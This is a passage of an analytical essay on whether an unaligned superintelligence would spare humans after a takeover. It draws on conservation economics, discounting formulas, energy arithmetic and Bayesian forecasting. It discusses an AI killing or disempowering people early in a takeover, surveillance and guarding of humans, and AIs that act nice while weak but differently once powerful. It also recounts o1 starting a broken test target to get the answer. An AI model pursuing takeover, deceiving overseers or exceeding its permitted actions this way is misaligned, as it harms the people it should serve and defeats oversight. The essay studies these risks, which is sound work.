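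δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. A digital mind that expects to last for millions of years would probably be at least that patient.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so the humans are trapped. The same inequality applies, but for a different reason. If the AI takes everything, people produce little, and s is what it can get from them then. A patient AI therefore taxes them as a sensible autocrat would, leaving enough to make work worthwhile. Thompson applies this even to slavery, arguing that an owner who profited from healthy, educated slaves would feed them, give them medical care and teach them, but only as far as doing so increased his profit.

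In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take zinc, so it gains nothing from the humans' future. The humans move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus, which the AI will steal, or just enough to live on. If they produce just enough to live on, the AI can steal very little and has to pay in advance for any zinc they have yet to produce. It pays if that later zinc is worth at least as much to it now as what it could get by ignoring the humans and using its time elsewhere. For example, if ignoring them is worth 8 to the AI and the zinc would be worth 10 if delivered immediately, the AI pays when it values later zinc at 80% or more of its immediate worth. Otherwise it ignores the humans, and they stay poor.

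Thompson drew the idea of refusing to produce from an earlier economist's work on bandits in precolonial Africa, where producers in the interior are thought to have protected themselves by having little to steal and selling on credit. The strategy works only if humans can hold out together, since any group that built up a surplus would give the AI something to take, but Thompson treats humanity as a single player. He also gives humans this choice only in the last case, so the trapped humans who pay taxes forever cannot refuse to produce. They therefore end up worse off than the humans in what is supposed to be the bleakest case, who receive the full price if the AI is patient.

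Thompson's last case also assumes that an AI that ignores humans leaves them with enough to live on. This assumption matters more for survival, because an AI whose industry was heating the planet would kill humans by ignoring them.

### If human work were worth nothing

All these bargains require human output to be worth something to the AI. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to buy something from a less capable producer because one's own time has better uses. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but it could leave the mining to them while it designed starships.

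Human labour should be compared with the machines a superintelligence could build, not with its own attention. Farmers who replaced their horses bought tractors rather than pulling the ploughs themselves. Even a very busy superintelligence would have no use for a human miner if it could build a simple machine that mined zinc for less than it cost to keep the miner alive. Comparative advantage means that trade would be worthwhile at some wage, but that wage could be too low to buy food.

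Thompson's numbers can be extended to show this. Suppose that the AI gets 30 units of zinc a year by taxing humans, and that machines on the same land would bring it R units a year, after a single outlay of C to clear the land and build them. Replacing the humans pays if

(R − 30) / (1 − δ) > C

With R at 31 and C at 50, replacing people benefits the AI once its discount factor δ is above 0.98. A more patient AI is therefore more likely to replace people, even for a tiny yearly gain, whereas in Thompson's model patience protects them.

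Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to do better than people at almost everything. They note in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that teams of humans and computers play chess better than a human but worse than a computer alone. An AI that wanted different points of view would not need humans to provide them, because it could design many kinds of mind that differ from one another more than people do, and run them on less energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling a billionaire a biscuit for far more than the shops charge. The sale works only if the billionaire wants a biscuit and can't get one for less elsewhere. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could eventually rearrange the atoms in a human body into a better trading partner.

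Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans have and harms them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans might pay it to be more careful, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But however hard they try, they have nothing to offer an AI that needs nothing from them. This is the case in which humans are most like a rare frog, because they have no means of bargaining.

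### Promises by the stronger side

Bargaining seems more promising earlier, while AIs still need people and people can still switch them off. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) giving AIs the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" describes the present relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans have reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose aims differ from theirs. The AI knows this and has reason to attack first, which gives humans even more reason to act quickly. Both sides would do better by leaving each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so. Promising AIs good treatment wouldn't solve the problem, because humans would gain little by keeping the promise. Trade would give both sides something to lose, because an AI that could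 earn and spend money would have reason to want further contracts, and so would its customers.

Contracts still need an enforcer. At first that would be human courts, which would make humans keep promises that AIs couldn't otherwise rely on. If the AIs later became much stronger than the courts, the promises that mattered would be the ones AIs made to humans, and nobody could enforce those. Thompson observes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power, for instance by fixing taxes in advance, because subjects who trust the ruler invest more. This again depends on the subjects producing something the ruler wants.

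In 1958 Maasai elders in northern Tanzania made a bargain with a stronger party, the colonial government. They agreed to leave the Serengeti so that it could become a park without people, and in return the government let them live with their cattle in the neighbouring Ngorongoro highlands. The following year the governor promised them that if their interests ever conflicted with those of the wildlife, theirs would come first. Later governments banned farming in Ngorongoro, and since 2022 Tanzania has been moving people to a village several hundred kilometres away, having planned to move more than 80,000. It called the scheme voluntary, but residents complained that the government was running down their clinics and schools to make them leave.

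Years of petitions and lawsuits did little to stop this. In August 2024 the government abolished the area's villages as legal units, which threatened to keep residents from voting where they lived. Thousands of Maasai blocked the road that takes tourists from Ngorongoro to the Serengeti. Within a week a court suspended the order, and a minister came and told the crowd that they would get their polling stations and services back. In December the president promised two commissions to look into the land disputes and the relocations, but did not end the scheme.

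It is hard to separate the effects of the blockade, the court and the coming elections. But the Maasai had been saying the same things for years, and the government responded quickly when they interfered with tourism, one of Tanzania's largest sources of foreign money. The original bargain had also left them with land the government needed, because the tourists' road runs through it. Humans who made a deal with a rising AI would also want to keep something it needed, but it is hard to think of anything a superintelligence couldn't eventually find a way to do without.

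### Humans as a danger

People who conserve pandas don't worry that the pandas will build a stronger rival to humanity, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence would have that worry about people. A humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The AI could prevent this by watching everybody closely enough, even as clever people tried to fool the watchers, or by killing them, which Soares thinks sounds much easier.

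Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent police for every human, who could also run the humans' housing and equipment. The commenter thought these police would not use much more energy than the people they guarded.

A rough calculation supports them. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Give each of 8.3 billion people guards that use ten times as much, and the total is 8.3 × 10¹² watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so for an AI that had captured most of its light the guards would use

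(8.3 × 10¹²) / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the supply, or about a fiftieth of a trillionth. Most people wouldn't need a guard in any case. Nobody can build a superintelligence without advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so an AI could watch the chip factories and data centres, or simply destroy them. A third commenter pointed out that a superintelligence is much better at building superintelligences than humans are, and should worry more about what its own side builds next.

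The same guards would be a much greater burden for an AI that had only just taken over, because they would need about 40% of the roughly 20 trillion watts that humanity currently uses. Christiano accepts that a fairly weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to win a conflict, or might carry out threats to make people back down. The danger humans pose therefore gives an AI the most reason to kill them early on, when they are hardest to guard. If they survived that period, they would be harmless and easy to spare.

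John Clark Levin, replying in 2026 to Greenblatt's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, doubts that people would stay passive while an AI's industry slowly made the Earth unlivable. He thinks that people faced with boiling oceans would fight desperately, and that either they would beat the AI before it became too strong or it would exterminate them to end the trouble. For people to die passively, the AI would have to disempower them almost instantly. It would also have to care enough to do so without killing them, but too little to mind billions of deaths afterwards. This combination seems unlikely to Levin.

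Levin expects AI to kill either rather few people or nearly everyone. Few would die if people defeated a dangerous AI early, if its powers were limited enough, or if its aims were close enough to what its makers intended. He thinks an AI that had taken over would most likely kill nearly everyone, perhaps leaving a small number in something like a zoo. Similarly, an army can protect civilians until it loses, and then a massacre may follow. He says air accidents show a similar pattern, since most kill nobody but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

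His point about resistance helps correct the picture of humans as a passive species in the AI's way, but it is weaker as a prediction of extermination. Conquerors have usually stopped killing once they had won, though often because the survivors could work and pay taxes. An AI with even a weak preference for human survival could take away people's weapons and communications and stop there. Rangers who remove a bear from a campsite try a tranquilliser dart before a bullet, unless the bear is already charging. How often an AI would face the equivalent of a charging bear depends on how evenly matched the two sides were when the fighting began.

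### Choosing the keeper

Unlike any conserved species, humans are building their possible keeper and can act before it becomes powerful. Today they can retrain a model that treats them badly, deny it chips and electricity, or switch it off.

This is probably the largest difference in humanity's favour, but it does much more to reduce the chance of a takeover than to improve how people would be treated after one. Anyone who asks what an unaligned AI would do with humans after a takeover is assuming that its makers failed and that it is too late to choose a better one. All that remains of the advantage is whatever part of the makers' intentions survived the failure.

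Developers also have to judge a powerful AI by how it behaves while it is weak. A weak AI depends on people, so it has good reasons to treat them well whatever its aims are. In the discussions that followed Christiano's argument, one commenter worried that training could therefore produce several dispositions that look like niceness and lead to different behavior only when the AI no longer needs anyone. For instance, an AI that would hold people forever to the preferences they had at the start might behave just like a nice one while it was weak. Another commenter replied that a decent person who gained enormous power might well stay decent, so an AI that had learned to be nice among equals might too. Both views are plausible, and nobody can safely test either on a real superintelligence.

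Most people can't change how a company trains its AI models, just as the Ogiek couldn't write Kenya's forest policy. If one company holds back for safety, a rival may go ahead.

Even with full control, a developer might not know which design to choose. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these should have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI that did gain power would take everything at once. But if machines could replace human workers, the patient AI would be the one to clear people off the land for a tiny yearly gain. Developers would have to decide how patient to make the AI before anyone knew what human work would be worth to it.

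## What conservation costs people and what sparing humanity would cost an AI

If people had nothing left to bargain with, their survival would depend on how much a superintelligence cared about them and how much it would have to give up to spare them. Human spending on nature shows how much people protect when their concern is fairly weak and protection is expensive.

### What people spend

The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) estimates that the world put $220 billion into protecting and restoring nature in 2023, or 0.2% of annual world output of about $110 trillion. The total includes some spending on farming and wastewater that few people would call conservation. Governments spent $82 billion on biodiversity and landscapes in their own countries, or about 0.07% of output.

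Governments supply 90% of the $220 billion. The largest private item, at about $7 billion, is biodiversity offsets, which developers buy to make up for habitat they destroy, often because a law requires it. Voluntary giving is therefore only a small share of the total, which is itself small.

UNEP thinks the $220 billion needs to grow to $571 billion a year by 2030, about half a percent of output, to meet the targets that countries have agreed on biodiversity, climate and land. *Financing Nature* (Paulson Institute, 2020) estimated that biodiversity alone needed $722–967 billion a year, then around 1% of output. It put actual spending in 2019 at $124–143 billion, nearly three times the 2012 level. The two reports count different things, so comparing their totals doesn't show how much spending has grown since 2019. But both imply that people could protect most of what they are losing for 1%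 of output or less and have chosen not to.

Far more money goes into activities that harm nature. UNEP's figure for 2023 is $7.3 trillion. UN News (2026) describes this as 30 dollars spent on destroying nature for every dollar spent on protecting it, which makes the harm sound more deliberate than it is. About $4.9 trillion of the total is private finance, which UNEP counts as harmful if it goes to a line of business that puts high pressure on nature, whatever a particular company does to limit the damage. By this method 88% of the finance for utilities is harmful, although hardly any of the investors intend to harm nature.

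The other $2.4 trillion is government subsidies, nearly half of them for fossil fuels. Governments almost doubled their fossil fuel subsidies in 2022, to $1.78 trillion, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The increase was about four times what the world spends on nature, so governments can find money on this scale quickly when voters want something badly enough.

### Species in the way

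People give up little to keep a species that lives where nobody wants to farm, fish or build, such as the small alpine plants high in the Scottish mountains. Keeping orangutans means giving up more, because they live in the lowland forests of Borneo and Sumatra, which are good places to grow oil palms. They keep losing forest even though few animals look more like people and they have plenty of donors.

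The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in Mexico's Gulf of California, is close to extinction because it drowns in nets that people set for shrimp and for the totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars in China. Mexico has banned the nets in the vaquita's habitat and has at times paid fishers to stay ashore, but illegal fishing has continued and only about ten vaquitas are left. Nobody wishes the vaquita harm. Replacing the income of everyone who fishes there would cost the world almost nothing, but most people who want the vaquita to survive live far away, and those who would have to stop fishing need the money.

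A single superintelligence wouldn't have this problem, because any concern it had for humans would belong to the same mind that would have to make sacrifices to protect them. It would only have to decide whether those sacrifices were worth making.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI trying to get as much energy as possible would probably surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm). Earth would freeze unless the AI left a gap for Earth's sunlight or lit the planet some other way.

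The sunlight that reaches Earth is easy to calculate. Earth blocks light like a flat disc with Earth's radius, R. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius d. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/d)² / 4 = (6,371 km / 149,600,000 km)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is 4.5 parts in ten billion. A gap in the swarm would need to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun is a disc and not a point. But collectors farther out could catch the light that missed Earth.

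Keeping only the people alive would take far less energy. Their bodies run on about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Growing food wastes a lot of energy, so the total would be higher, but even a thousand times as much would be well below the share of sunlight that reaches Earth.

### The price of waiting

Sparing humanity would mainly slow an AI down. An AI that had just taken over would have most of its industry on Earth, and it would have to limit that industry's growth, because growing as fast as possible would make the planet too hot for people. The sunlight it would give up is probably a minor loss by comparison.

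Suppose the AI starts with the 20 trillion watts humanity uses today and doubles its energy use every month. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. After six months the extra heat is about 1% of what Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by roughly two thirds of a degree. The planet is more than 30 degrees hotter after a year and nearly 100 degrees hotter after 14 months. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have to move its growth into space after about half a year, sooner than it otherwise would.

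Sparing humanity might delay an AI only briefly, since it would need to move most of its industry into space fairly soon anyway. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, should expect a delay of hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, also estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

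A month matters to an AI with cosmic ambitions because the universe is expanding, and galaxies keep moving out of reach. Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses an estimate of about four billion galaxies that a civilization from Earth could still colonise. In the comments Nesov adds that every few years of delay loses one of them. If "a few" is three, a month's delay loses on average 1/36 of a galaxy, and the share lost is

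(1/36) / (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²

or seven trillionths. A whole year's delay would lose about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, still less than a tenth of a billionth.

This is consistent with the published guesses. Christiano thinks an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecked the planet would take less than that. Keeping them only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. Nesov mentions an option that would take even less, in which the AI lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and the contents of the internet, with AIs that pretend to be people as the first society.

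| What the AI keeps | Rough share of its resources | What happens to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Earth much as it is | Probably under a billionth | They live on |
| People in shelters | Less than that | They live on but lose the natural world |
| Digital copies | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Their bodies die, and copies may live on |
| Genetic data and archives | Almost nothing | They all die |

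Freezing a plant's seeds costs conservationists much less than buying the hillside where it grows, and the seeds are enough if they only want to keep the plant from going extinct. An AI would likewise have a reason to choose whichever option satisfied its concern with the fewest resources. It would leave Earth alone only if it cared about something the less demanding options would fail to preserve.

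### Comparing the two

People devote about two thousandths of world output to nature. Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would take between a trillionth and a billionth of an AI's resources, a share two million to two billion times smaller. An AI a million times less generous towards humans than people are towards nature would still be willing to devote twice his highest estimate.

This comparison is a little too favourable, because the $220 billion covers every other species and humans are only one. The ferret insemination research cost about 40 billionths of one year's world output, and the Svalbard seed vault costs about ten billionths a year. Both shares are much closer to what sparing humans would take, but still higher.

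Christiano makes the same point in dollars. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth is about $100,000 a year, less than many towns spend on their parks.

The difference in scale is a good reason to doubt that an AI would repeat conservation's worst failures. People are clearing the orangutans' forest because they want palm oil more than orangutans. If the profit from clearing a whole forest were a few cents, even people who cared very little about orangutans would probably leave it standing. But this reasoning assumes that the AI cares somewhat about humans, and that it judges what it would give up to spare them as a share of everything it will ever have.

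### The billionaire and the $77

Some people argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky disputed this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He multiplied Earth's share of the Sun's light by the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and got about $77. Arnault would never notice losing $77, but he wouldn't send it to you unless he wanted to.

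Yudkowsky is right that an AI that places no value at all on human survival wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of resources to spare humanity. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI doesn't have to choose between the asteroids and Earth.

When the essay was discussed on LessWrong, under the title *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, several people objected to the use of Arnault as an example. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, so a guess that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. One commenter suggested a fairer comparison, in which you own a company that makes $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into a business making $170 billion a year. You then ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Another commenter thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien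 species.

A commenter on Nesov's essay notes that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, paid for an expedition that raised Apollo rocket engines from the Atlantic seabed, and that he chose the cause himself. Somebody who needed $77 couldn't have redirected the money to themselves. Similarly, an AI that used a billionth of its resources on its favourite piece of history might choose something other than people.

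Another participant illustrated this objection by imagining a distant descendant of today's GPT models refusing to spare Earth. It explains that humans are only one of its many predecessors, and if it gave them a planet, all the earlier GPTs would want one too. If each claimant received a billionth of the AI's resources, a billion claimants would use up everything it had. Others replied that humans are special because they built the first AIs, or because they already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them.

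How much this objection matters depends on how many other things the AI cares about as much as it cares about humans. If it cared a little about every weaker creature that already existed, as kindness in Christiano's sense requires, humans might be competing with millions of other species at most, since Earth has only a few million and most of them need the same planet. If it cared equally about every creature that could exist, humans would have little chance of being picked.

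### When a billionth is a galaxy

One month's delay loses only seven trillionths of the reachable universe, but that is 1/36 of a galaxy, or nearly three billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion.

Whether this matters depends on how the AI values having more. Write G for the number of galaxies it could have, ε for the share it gives up by sparing people, and h for the value it places on their survival. Suppose it values every galaxy equally, so that its total value is G + h if people live. It spares them only if

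h > εG

If sparing humanity meant a month's delay, the AI would do it only if h, the value it places on humanity, exceeded the value of the three billion stars it would lose, so an AI that valued humanity at a million stars would let everyone die.

Now suppose that each extra galaxy matters less to the AI the more it already has, and that its total value is ln G + h. Giving up a share ε then reduces its value by almost exactly ε, however large the universe is, so it spares people if

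h > ε ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹²

If an AI of this kind valued human survival as much as 1% more galaxies, it would value human survival more than a billion times as much as the lost month.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes gave an example that shows how easy this is to overlook. An AI loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. Killing everybody would lose it about 8.3 billion points, as many as it would gain from 8.3 million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to save people, because they were worth far more to it than the solar system. But if every three years of delay loses the AI a galaxy, it loses almost four million stars an hour, so it would wait only a little over two hours. It would then let people have their sunlight, which is worth less than a millionth of a point to it, but they would already be dead unless it had found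 somewhere to put them.

People mostly don't value things this way. A second house means less to its owner than the first, and most people would refuse to kill everyone on a distant planet for an extra galaxy. An AI might differ from people in just one of its wants and still behave as though it valued every galaxy equally. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a hundred separate wants, it will probably be able to satisfy at least one of them slightly better with more energy, however much it already has. If the AI adds all its wants together, that one will outweigh the others once the stakes are billions of stars. It wouldn't outweigh them in an AI that gave each want its own share of resources.

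Some concern for others also works as a limit on what one may do, so it isn't weighed against the value of stars. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs trained on human culture to pick up a respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no urge to create humans if there weren't any, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those it found. It could also build the same limit into any more single-minded successor. The argument about galaxies therefore applies to an AI that cares only about how much of something exists, values each unit equally and recognises no such limits, and nobody knows whether training produces AIs like that.

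### Impatience

The figure of seven trillionths also assumes that the AI, unlike human investors, doesn't mind when it gets its resources. If an AI valued next year's resources 5% less than this year's, a month's delay would reduce the value of its whole future by about 0.4%. That is twice the share of output that people spend on nature, and people have not been willing to spend enough to save most threatened species. At that level of impatience, the huge difference in scale between the human case and the AI's would disappear.

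Much less impatience would still matter. A month's delay would reduce the future's value to the AI by less than a billionth only if the AI discounted the future by no more than about a millionth of a percent a year. Greenblatt mentions a loss of one part in a million for a month's delay as roughly the level at which impatience could outweigh a very small motive. That corresponds to a discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year, which no human would notice.

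An AI could be impatient without anything like an investor's discount rate. For instance, it might badly want to finish a task someone gave it. A race with other AIs would have a similar effect.

Greenblatt gives two reasons to worry less about impatience. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially one that would take years to plan and carry out, and it should be more willing to accept a deal from people who offer it something now. Impatient AIs may therefore be rarer among those that take over than among AIs in general. These reasons apply most to AIs impatient enough to lose interest in a takeover. An AI that discounted the future by 0.01% a year would have nearly as much reason to take over as a perfectly patient one, but a month's delay would reduce the value of the future to it by about eight parts in a million, which is thousands of times the top of Christiano's range.

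### Priorities too small to act on

People often fail to do things they would like to do, even when those things take little effort. In many countries, far more people approve of organ donation than register as donors. Greenblatt raises a similar worry, that an AI with a tiny concern for humans might never act on it.

An AI would fail to spare humans through inattention only if its attention were scarce. That is hard to believe of a system that can run millions of copies of itself, since one copy could spend a year thinking about humans without affecting the others. The AI would also keep encountering people in places where it wanted to build, and they would tell it that they wanted to live. It would therefore get far more reminders than a person who is willing to donate their organs but hasn't registered.

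Timing seems the more realistic danger. Somebody who forgets to register can do it next year, but if an AI first thought seriously about people after a year of building on Earth, most of them would already be dead. It would need to care enough to consider them in the first few months, when it would also be busy with everything else that follows a takeover.

### Better uses close at hand

Earth is a tiny share of the resources an AI could eventually reach, but the AI would be based there for its first few years. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Until its probes reach other stars, an AI is mostly limited to the solar system, where only Earth has factories, mines and power lines.

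Soares argues that the living world would be worth burning for energy to an AI. His rough recollection is that a square metre of it holds about ten times as much energy as a solar panel of that size could collect in a day, and he argues that an early burst of energy could mean reaching a few more galaxies. His figure is plausible for a forest, but much of Earth's surface has little living matter on it. All living things together contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight in about a day and a half. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error next to the delay from keeping the planet livable, and these numbers support him.

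One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared Earth to a national park because it makes up only about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets. Someone replied that the comparison looks worse if one weights land by productivity. The objection is fair, because people have tended to put parks on mountains and deserts that nobody could farm, while an AI that spared Earth would give up its best site during the months when it most needed one.

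The AI might also want Earth for something it liked better than people. Christiano mentions that an AI might specifically want to turn Earth into a giant data centre. Another commenter imagined one that liked a certain process in the human brain and covered the world in chips that imitated it. Such an AI might set aside a billionth of its resources for humanlike things and still spend none of it on actual humans, because the chips would give it more of what it liked for the same energy.

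An AI with modest wants would have no reason to take over the whole planet, but Yudkowsky doubts that such AIs will end up in charge. If a company built an AI that went into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as an early sign of the persistence that companies reward. During a test of its hacking skills, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and make it output the answer. Greenblatt agrees that some AIs may not want fast growth, but where several share power, one that does want it could be enough to ruin the planet.

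### Neither useful nor costly

Nesov uses the way people treat animals to argue that humans would do fairly well under a superintelligence. People mostly harm animals for one of two reasons. Some animals are useful, such as the chickens on factory farms, which suffer as a side effect of producing cheap meat and eggs. Others are a burden to protect, because they damage crops, live on valuable land or can be saved only if people coordinate. Nesov thinks humans would be neither useful nor a burden to a fully developed superintelligence. It would have no work for them, so it would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions to make the work cheaper. They also couldn't hurt it, and looking after them would take almost none of its resources.

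The argument depends on the AI having at least a slight wish for humans to survive. Nesov thinks training on human writing might well produce one, similar to most people's unwillingness to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe. If it does, he expects people to have a good life within whatever resources they receive, because a superintelligence that had decided to keep them would have no reason to do it badly. He calls this outcome permanent disempowerment because people would have no say over the rest of the universe and would never get more than a tiny share of it. He puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance that people get a large part of the universe at about 2%.

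People might end up alive but powerless under AIs that valued them to very different degrees. An AI that gave people a trillionth of its resources would leave them in that position, and so would one that gave them a thousandth, which is a billion times as much. A commenter instead called this outcome a fragile balance, arguing that people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and get real power if it valued them slightly more.

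The more serious objection is that people would need a negligible share of the AI's resources only later. When the AI has just taken over, its energy supply is about what humanity's is now, and people's bodies alone run on the equivalent of 4% of it. Their farms and pastures take up more than a third of the world's land. For a year or two, people would be in much the same position as the orangutans, living on land that somebody more powerful wanted for something else. If the AI's energy supply doubled every month, the share used by people's bodies would take about two years to fall below a billionth, and the AI would have to decide whether to protect people long before then.

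A patient AI wouldn't mind sparing humanity, since it would compare what it gave up with everything it would ever have. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that discounted the future even slightly might convert the living world into computers before thinking about humans.

Nesov replied that the AI could get through the early period, when sparing humans would require the most sacrifice, by digitising everyone and rebuilding them when it was more convenient, or by restarting humanity from genetic data alone. He acknowledged that the second method would kill everyone now alive, but he counted it as preserving the future of humanity. This is a good argument that if a superintelligence had a slight concern for humans, humans of some kind would exist a thousand years after a takeover. Whether any of today's people would survive depends on what the AI was willing to give up in its first year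 or two.

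## How far the precedent can move a forecast

A forecaster who thinks conservation is evidence about AI still has to decide how many percentage points it should move their forecast. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. The answer depends mostly on how likely it is that people and AIs would spare the weak for the same reasons.

### A worked example

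The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. To take account of some evidence E, multiply the odds of a hypothesis H by how much more likely E is if H is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence changes nothing.

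All the numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the hypothesis that an unaligned AI spares humans after taking over, and let E be the fact that people conserve other species. What people did in the past can't depend on what an AI does later, but both might depend on whether powerful minds in general tend to spare weak ones. Suppose that H has a 10% chance before anyone considers conservation. Suppose also that people would conserve species with probability 0.8 if minds of that sort spare the weak, and 0.2 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are

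(1/9) × 4 = 4/9

which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

That calculation assumes people and superintelligences are the same sort of mind. Now suppose there is only a 25% chance that human conservation shares its causes with whatever an AI would do. Otherwise it is just a fact about people, with a probability of 0.2 whether or not AIs spare anybody. Then

P(E | H) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

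P(E | not H) = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.2

The likelihood ratio falls to 1.75, and the 10% forecast rises only to about 16%. If r is the chance of shared causes, the ratio in this example is 1 + 3r.

| Chance of shared causes (r) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the AI spares humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 16% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 75% | 3.25 | 27% |
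| 100% | 4 | 31% |

Many of the disanalogies affect the forecast by changing r. It should be lower if courts and petitioners explain much of human conservation, and higher if AIs absorb human attitudes from human writing. Nobody has measured r, and a reasonable person could probably pick any value from 5% to 50%, which gives forecasts between 11% and 22%.

Learning more about conservation doesn't remove this limit. Suppose historians worked out exactly why people spare other species, and the probabilities in the case of shared causes went from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0. With r still at 25%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, and the forecast would reach only 23%.

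Philosophers of physics have had a similar argument about black holes. Nobody can check up close Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation, so physicists have made fluids that trap sound much as a black hole traps light. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) distinguishes these experiments from ordinary analogies because the experimenters deliberately make the fluid fit assumptions they also apply to black holes. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that this is circular, because the fluid is evidence about black holes only for someone who already accepts that the same model describes both, and testing more fluids doesn't change that.

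If the objection means that evidence of uncertain relevance is worthless, it seems too strong, because a 25% chance of relevance still moved the invented forecast by six points. But seed banks provide no basis for the 25% estimate itself. Conservation is also a worse stand-in than the fluids, because people weren't designed to resemble a superintelligence.

People know about zoos and nature reserves long before they think about AI takeover, so a forecaster's 10% may already reflect them, in which case multiplying by 1.75 would count them twice. Paul Bartha, whose test for analogies is whether the same causes operate in both cases, goes further and argues that analogies can't in principle confirm anything in Bayesian terms. A forecaster can try to imagine the number they would have chosen if they didn't know that people conserve anything, but this is hard to do honestly.

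The example also omits the species that people drove extinct. Suppose the whole human record, nature reserves and extinctions included, is only twice as likely if minds of that sort spare the weak as if they don't (0.4 against 0.2). At r = 25%, the likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and the forecast rises from 10% to 12%. Someone who thought the record was mainly destructive would use a ratio below 1, and the precedent would make them more pessimistic.

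### A sample of one

Humans deposited all 1.4 million seed samples in the Svalbard vault, and most came from countries that copy one another's laws and attend the same conferences, so the samples are not 1.4 million independent pieces of evidence about powerful minds. A forecaster would learn more from a second intelligent species that had independently started keeping seed banks than from another thousand seed banks on Earth.

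Humans also started conserving species late. Our species is around 300,000 years old, and organised efforts to stop extinctions go back about a century and a half. Anyone judging humanity by its record up to 1850 would have found plenty of hunting reserves and sacred groves, but very little effort to save a species from extinction.

People may have begun to conserve things because they had become rich and secure enough to afford it. In that case a superintelligence, which would be far richer, might start almost at once. Or people may have acted only after they had seen a great deal of destruction and had time to regret it. An AI that needed the same lesson would probably learn it too late for humans, whose fate it might settle in its first year or two. We can't tell from a single history which explanation is right.

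It isn't even clear whether the human case counts as a success. An old formula for estimating a probability from very little data, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With one case, the estimate is 2/3 if humans count as a species that spares the weak and 1/3 if they don't. Humans have sometimes spared the weak and sometimes not, so the estimate depends on how the forecaster classifies them.

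### Counting extinctions

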